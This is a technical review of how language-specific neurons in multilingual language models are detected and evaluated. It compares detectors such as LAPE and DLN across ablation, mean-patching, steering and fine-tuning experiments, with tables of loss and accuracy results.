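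The fixed 1% cut-off adds to the turnover. Neurons that respond to Devanagari or Cyrillic letters can fill many places in the native-script run but have little to respond to in the romanised one. Because the number of places is fixed, other neurons must replace them, even if their own behaviour has not changed. A Hindi neuron that responds equally to both scripts might qualify only in the second run. Romanising one language at a time and comparing each neuron's activation probabilities directly would separate these effects from a real change in behaviour.

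LAPE selects some of the same neurons in both scripts, though these are a minority of its selections. Their activations predicted a language's family, grammar and sound system better than those of neurons selected in only one script, so they may be better candidates for neurons that respond to the language itself.

The researchers also tested Hindi neurons by replacing their activations with averages from English. In Llama-3-8B, replacing the neurons specific to the native script multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.7, while replacing those selected in both scripts multiplied it by only 1.06. The pattern was reversed in Gemma-2-2B, where the factors were 0.68 for the script-specific neurons and 2.2 for those selected in both scripts. The measurements are also puzzling, because the changes reported for Llama-3.2-1B imply a starting perplexity of more than 2,000 on English, far higher than a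 working language model should have on ordinary sentences. These tests therefore do not establish which group of neurons matters more.

### Chinese, Japanese and other pairs

Several detectors assign some of the same neurons to both Chinese and Japanese, and the script results make shared characters a more plausible explanation. Kojima and colleagues had already suggested this explanation for Llama2. If LAPE neurons respond mainly to written forms, a neuron for common Chinese characters will also be active on much Japanese text, even though the two languages have very different grammars.

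The romanisation experiment does not test this directly, because it mainly compares each language's native and romanised sets with each other and with English. A better test would be to rewrite the same Japanese sentences entirely in kana, the Japanese syllabic scripts, and rerun the detector with everything else unchanged. Neurons that respond to Chinese characters should stop responding, while neurons that respond to shared vocabulary or topics might stay active. The model would have to understand the kana version well enough for the comparison to be fair.

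Hindi, Urdu and Marathi can be used to test, with natural text, whether a detector finds neurons that respond to language or to script. The everyday spoken forms of Hindi and Urdu are very similar, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a Perso-Arabic script. Marathi is less similar to Hindi but also uses Devanagari. If the neurons respond to language, Hindi should share more of them with Urdu, and if they respond to script, it should share more with Marathi.

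## Whether deactivation tests can say which detector is right

Nobody has a list of the true French neurons in any model, so most papers judge a detector by disabling the neurons it selects. The detector passes if disabling the neurons it selects for French harms the model's French and little else. This test can show that a set of neurons matters to a language, but it is much less reliable for ranking detectors, because the ranking can change with the size of the sets, how the neurons are disabled and how harm is measured.

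### What a fair comparison needs

Each detector should supply the same number of neurons. Many papers compare sets of different sizes, and some then divide the damage by the number of neurons. That corrects for size only if damage grows in proportion to it. Armstrong and colleagues ranked the neurons of Mistral-7B by their preference for Chinese and zeroed increasing shares of them:

| Neurons zeroed | Rise in Chinese loss, minus random damage (nats) | Rise per 1,000 neurons |
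|---|---|---|
| 2,293 (0.5%) | 6.09 | 2.66 |
| 9,175 (2%) | 8.58 | 0.94 |
| 22,937 (5%) | 9.03 | 0.39 |

The model and the ranking are the same in every row, but the damage per neuron falls almost sevenfold as the set grows. Dividing by the count would therefore favour a detector that selects small sets. It can also favour large sets if neurons compensate for one another. Patching DLN's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in two separate groups did only about half as much damage as patching them all at once.

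Random controls measure how much harm comes from disabling any set of neurons of the same size, and they should be drawn from the same layers as the selected neurons. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the damage done by one random set spread across the network, although their Spanish and Chinese neurons lie mostly in the final layers. Disabling thousands of neurons near the output might do more harm in any language than disabling as many elsewhere. But position can't explain their main result, because damage due to position alone would have affected both languages, and zeroing the 9,175 Chinese neurons raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats.

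Using a single random set is a bigger problem on small tests. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing the random set raised accuracy on 150 mathematics problems from 30.7% to 36.0%, which is probably noise. As a result, zeroing the neurons for computer code lowered accuracy by 17.3 points relative to the random set, but by only 12.0 points relative to the intact model. Averaging over several random sets would reduce this error.

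A fair test must also include off-target languages, because otherwise a set of neurons that harms every language can look specific to one. PLND's summarisation test did not rule this out. The choice of off-target test matters too. Zeroing one of Armstrong and colleagues' sets had almost no average effect on the loss for other kinds of ordinary text. But zeroing the code neurons lowered scores on mathematics problems written in English by 16 to 24 points, more than zeroing the English neurons did in any of the three models.

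Finally, the intervention should not favour one detector's definition of a language-specific neuron. This is the hardest requirement to meet.

### Zero-ablation against mean-patching

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports results for both interventions on the same neuron sets. The table shows how much Llama-3.1-8B's loss rises, in nats, on each set's own language.

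| Language | LAPE, zero-ablation | DLN, zero-ablation | DLN, mean-patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 0.121 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.066 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 0.406 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 0.239 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 0.834 | 1.596 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.20 |

Deactivating DLN's neuron sets causes about twice as much damage as deactivating LAPE's (0.57 on average) under mean-patching, but slightly less under zero-ablation. Because DLN's sets are smaller, they cause more damage per neuron under both methods, though the ratio falls from 4.9 times LAPE's under mean-patching to 2.4 times under zero-ablation.

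In the other two models, DLN and LAPE have almost equal averages under zero-ablation: 0.57 and 0.56 in SmolLM3-3B, and 1.43 and 1.38 in Qwen3-4B. LAPE leads in Qwen3-4B for Chinese, Indonesian, Japanese and Spanish. With mean-patching, the lead switches to DLN for Spanish and to LAPE for French.

Across the three models and seven languages, DLN does more damage in 14 of 21 cases under mean-patching and in 13 under zero-ablation. The choice of intervention changes the size of DLN's advantage much more than how often it has one.

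The paper attributes the English result to how far each replacement value lies from the neurons' usual activations on English. The distance is about half a standard deviation for zero and 1.6 for the average over other languages. The paper concludes that models contain two kinds of language specificity, one in how often neurons are active and one in how their activations are distributed. It also concludes that DLN shows its full advantage only when the intervention matches its definition.

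This explanation is convincing for English but incomplete for other languages. The paper describes the damage from the two interventions as relatively similar outside English. That is roughly true of LAPE's sets, but the damage rises elevenfold for DLN's Spanish set and fourfold for its French set. The average neuron in the Spanish set has an activation of 1.17 on Spanish and −0.01 on other languages, so setting such a neuron to zero should have nearly the same effect as setting it to its other-language average.

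A few unusual neurons may cause the extra damage. About a dozen neurons, or 2% of the Spanish set, have a negative average activation on Spanish. If these neurons are active in other languages, mean-patching switches them on, as it does with many of the English ones. The paper does not test them separately.

Matching the intervention to the detector also makes the comparison partly circular. DLN selects neurons whose activations differ between languages, and mean-patching shifts each neuron's average activation across that difference. Mean-patching also improves LAPE's result, raising its average damage in all three models, but it raises DLN's much more.

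A useful third intervention would replace each activation with one recorded on a random token in another language. This would reproduce the whole distribution that DLN uses, whereas mean-patching gives a neuron the same value on every token. The replacement would still favor detectors that select neurons by their differences, so papers should report zero-ablation as well.

### Controlling for the size of the shift

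Mean-patching moves DLN's neurons far by design, so the damage might come from the size of the shift rather than the choice of neurons. The DLN study tested this with random neurons that neither DLN nor LAPE had selected. It took the same number from each layer and shifted each by as many standard deviations as the DLN neuron it replaced. The table gives averages over the seven languages in Llama-3.1-8B, with three random draws for the controls.

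| Neurons shifted | On-target damage (nats) | Off-target damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| DLN's sets | 1.198 | 0.006 |
| Random, same shift | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Random, half the shift | 0.006 | Not stated |

The random neurons did about 1% as much damage as DLN's neurons, and they harmed other languages just as much as the target language. In SmolLM3-3B, the random neurons did 0.010 nats of on-target damage and DLN's did 1.395. Shifting arbitrary neurons in those layers by the same number of standard deviations therefore does not do comparable damage.

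The random-neuron control does not rule out every effect of size. It matches shifts in standard deviations, so it barely changes a random neuron whose activation barely varies. The neurons' combined effect may also differ. If 616 neurons push a layer's output with equal strength, the total change is 616 times that of one neuron when they all push in the same direction, but only about 25 times (√616) when their directions are unrelated. DLN's Spanish neurons may push in similar directions because they respond to the same language, while random neurons probably do not. A stricter control would match the total change in each block's output.

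There is also no equivalent control for LAPE's neurons. The existing control supports DLN's claim to have found important neurons, but not its claim to have found better ones than LAPE.

### Accuracy on reading and mathematics

The DLN study repeated the mean-patching on Belebele, with 900 reading-comprehension questions per language, and on MGSM, with 250 mathematics problems per language. MGSM covers only five of the seven languages. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on each set's own language.

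| Model | Test | LAPE | Revised entropy score | DLN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Belebele | 2.75 | 1.22 | 4.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MGSM | 6.96 | 4.40 | 9.44 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Belebele | 2.46 | 1.25 | 5.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MGSM | 3.60 | 0.72 | 7.76 |

Deactivating the neurons DLN selected lowered accuracy most in all four comparisons, so the damage extends beyond next-token prediction. No detector's neurons, when deactivated, changed accuracy in other languages by more than 0.9 points on average.

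Much of DLN's lead on MGSM in Llama-3.1-8B comes from English, where deactivating its neurons lowered the score by 12 points and deactivating LAPE's lowered it by 0.4. Without English, the average falls are 8.8 points for DLN and 8.6 for LAPE. In the other three comparisons, DLN still leads when English is excluded. The study did not repeat these tests with zero-ablation, so it is unclear how much of the lead depends on mean-patching.

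The falls in accuracy are also modest compared with the rises in loss. Patching the Spanish set in Llama-3.1-8B multiplied perplexity on Spanish by more than six but lowered Belebele accuracy by only 7.1 points. On Belebele, the model's answer is the option with the highest probability, so damage that lowers the probability of all four options equally leaves the answer unchanged.

The average falls also include changes in both directions. Across all seven languages, patching DLN's sets in Llama-3.1-8B turned 612 correct Belebele answers into wrong ones and 301 wrong answers into correct ones. The falls were statistically significant for every detector in every comparison except the revised score on MGSM in SmolLM3-3B. These tests compared each detector's results with those of the intact model, not with those of the other detectors.

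### Amplifying neurons instead of disabling them

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* compared the neurons LAPE selects with a simpler set, those that stay above zero throughout every sentence in a language. In its test with factual sentences, the steering score is how often an intervention makes the answer in the language the neurons are associated with more likely relative to the answer in the prompt's language.

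The table shows averages over 14 target languages for prompts in Indonesian. Amplifying a neuron means fixing its activation at its highest sentence average in the target language. If the neurons support the target language, amplifying them should give a high percentage and zeroing them should give a low one.

| Model | LAPE, amplified | Always active, amplified | LAPE, zeroed | Always active, zeroed |
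|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 96% | 87% | 44% | 48% |
| Gemma2-2B | 96% | 70% | 45% | 25% |
| SeaLLMs-v3-1.5B | 99% | 91% | 44% | 25% |

Amplifying and zeroing neurons can give opposite rankings. LAPE's neurons do better than the always-active neurons when amplified, but the always-active neurons do better in two of the three models when zeroed. The results of zeroing also vary with the prompt language, since the always-active neurons do better in all three models with English prompts but LAPE's do better in two with Estonian prompts.

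Oddly, zeroing LAPE's English neurons made the English answer to Indonesian prompts relatively more likely in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers also amplified neurons during ordinary tasks in six models. Amplifying a language's own LAPE neurons changed average accuracy by at most 1.3 points on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered average accuracy on one of these tests, XWinograd, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, by 3.4 to 7.2 points. Amplifying always-active neurons generally lowered performance in both cases.

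The paper attributes LAPE's better results to its greater specificity. That is plausible, but the always-active sets are much larger and overlap more between languages, so set size could explain some of the difference. The steering score also records only the direction of a change, so a negligible shift counts as much as a large one. A comparison with equal numbers of LAPE, always-active and random neurons would show whether specificity matters.

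### A negative control that kept up

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, used LAPE to decide which neurons to train. They fine-tuned nine models on sentence pairs in Chinese and Yami, an endangered Austronesian language of Taiwan. In the feed-forward blocks, training could change only the neurons in a mask covering at most 1% of the total. The mask did not restrict training in the attention layers.

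LAPE selected the neurons in the Yami mask by comparing Yami with Chinese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Arabic. A random mask contained the same number of neurons. A third mask, the negative control, contained neurons that LAPE had selected for Russian, Vietnamese and Korean, which are unrelated to Yami. It shared almost no neurons with the Yami mask.

The table shows how the Yami mask compared with the alternatives in BLEU, the translation score.

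| Yami mask compared with | Difference in BLEU | 95% interval | Models with a difference in that direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mask | +0.29 | −0.82 to 1.24 | 6 of 9 |
| Negative control | +0.72 | −0.11 to 1.67 | 5 of 9 |
| No mask | −3.75 | −4.65 to −2.90 | 9 of 9 |

The Yami mask had no clear advantage over masks for unrelated languages. Masks for Filipino, for five Austronesian languages together and for English scored about 3 to 4 points below the negative control. But the training data for those masks paired Yami with Filipino or English instead of Chinese, so the lower scores may be unrelated to the neurons.

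The experiment doesn't show that the masks are equally good, because the intervals include a gain of more than one BLEU point for the Yami mask. Training the attention layers may also have produced most of the improvement in every condition. Fine-tuning can give a neuron a new function, so the result is weak evidence of which neurons a model already uses for a language. Mondal and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, which also found no benefit over random neurons, have the same limitation.

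The negative control is still a useful model for deactivation tests. Random neurons differ from the neurons LAPE selects in many ways besides language. For example, LAPE's neurons are highly active in at least one language and cluster in certain layers. Neurons that the same detector selects for an unrelated language share most of these properties, so they are a stricter control than random neurons.

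A grid that tests every language's set on every language already includes this comparison, but the sets usually differ in size. In Llama-3.1-8B, DLN's Indonesian set has 915 neurons and its Chinese set has 27. If deactivating the Chinese set did little damage to Indonesian, that would therefore be weak evidence that the Indonesian set is special.

### What damage to a set leaves open

A set can pass the deactivation test because of only a few of its neurons. If a dozen of DLN's 616 Spanish neurons caused most of the damage to Spanish, the other 604 would still count as correctly identified. Researchers could check for this by disabling many random halves of the set and, for each neuron, comparing the average damage when it is disabled with the average when it isn't. A detector that found only the important dozen would then look better than one that also included 604 irrelevant neurons.

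Redundancy causes the opposite error. The shuffled-word experiment in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* may be an example. In two Llama models, zeroing the neurons that LAPE selected with both normal and shuffled word order raised perplexity much more than zeroing random sets of equal size. Zeroing the neurons selected only with normal word order had weaker effects and even lowered perplexity on English and French.

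The paper suggests that the second group is largely redundant, so the model can work without it. But zeroing neurons that contribute nothing useful would give much the same result. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to disable the neurons together with others that might replace them.

The effect of removing information can also depend on the layer. Srivastav removed the direction that separates Chinese from English in a small Qwen model. Removing it in early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters in the output close to its usual 89%, possibly because later layers restored the missing information. Removing it at layer 24 cut the share to 18%, which Srivastav interprets as the model defaulting to English, not as proof that the direction is strictly necessary for Chinese. The same caution applies to deactivating neurons, because a change in output language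 may reflect the model's default behavior.

### When steering and loss disagree

Steering tests rank the detectors differently from tests of prediction loss. The table compares LAPE's neuron sets with DLN's single-language sets in three models. The damage figures are averages under mean-patching, and the last two columns show how often attempts to switch the output language succeeded in the DLN study.

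| Model | Detector | On-target damage (nats) | Switched from English | Switched to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 0.57 | 0.5% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DLN | 1.20 | 59% | 14% |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | 0.59 | 0% | 51% |
| SmolLM3-3B | DLN | 1.40 | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B | LAPE | 1.61 | 37% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | DLN | 1.85 | 68% | 73% |

DLN's neurons do more damage when deactivated and are better at switching the model from English, while LAPE's are better at switching it to Chinese. Adding DLN's multi-language neurons, which include most of its Chinese neurons, puts DLN ahead for Chinese too in all three models.

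In the steering experiments, the researchers suppressed the original language by zeroing LAPE's neurons but mean-patching DLN's. Some of the difference in results could therefore come from the intervention rather than the detectors.

Even with identical interventions, the two kinds of test could rank the detectors differently because they measure different things. For example, a neuron that helps with French grammar may not affect whether the model writes in French. A paper that reported only one column of this table could put either detector first, depending on the column.
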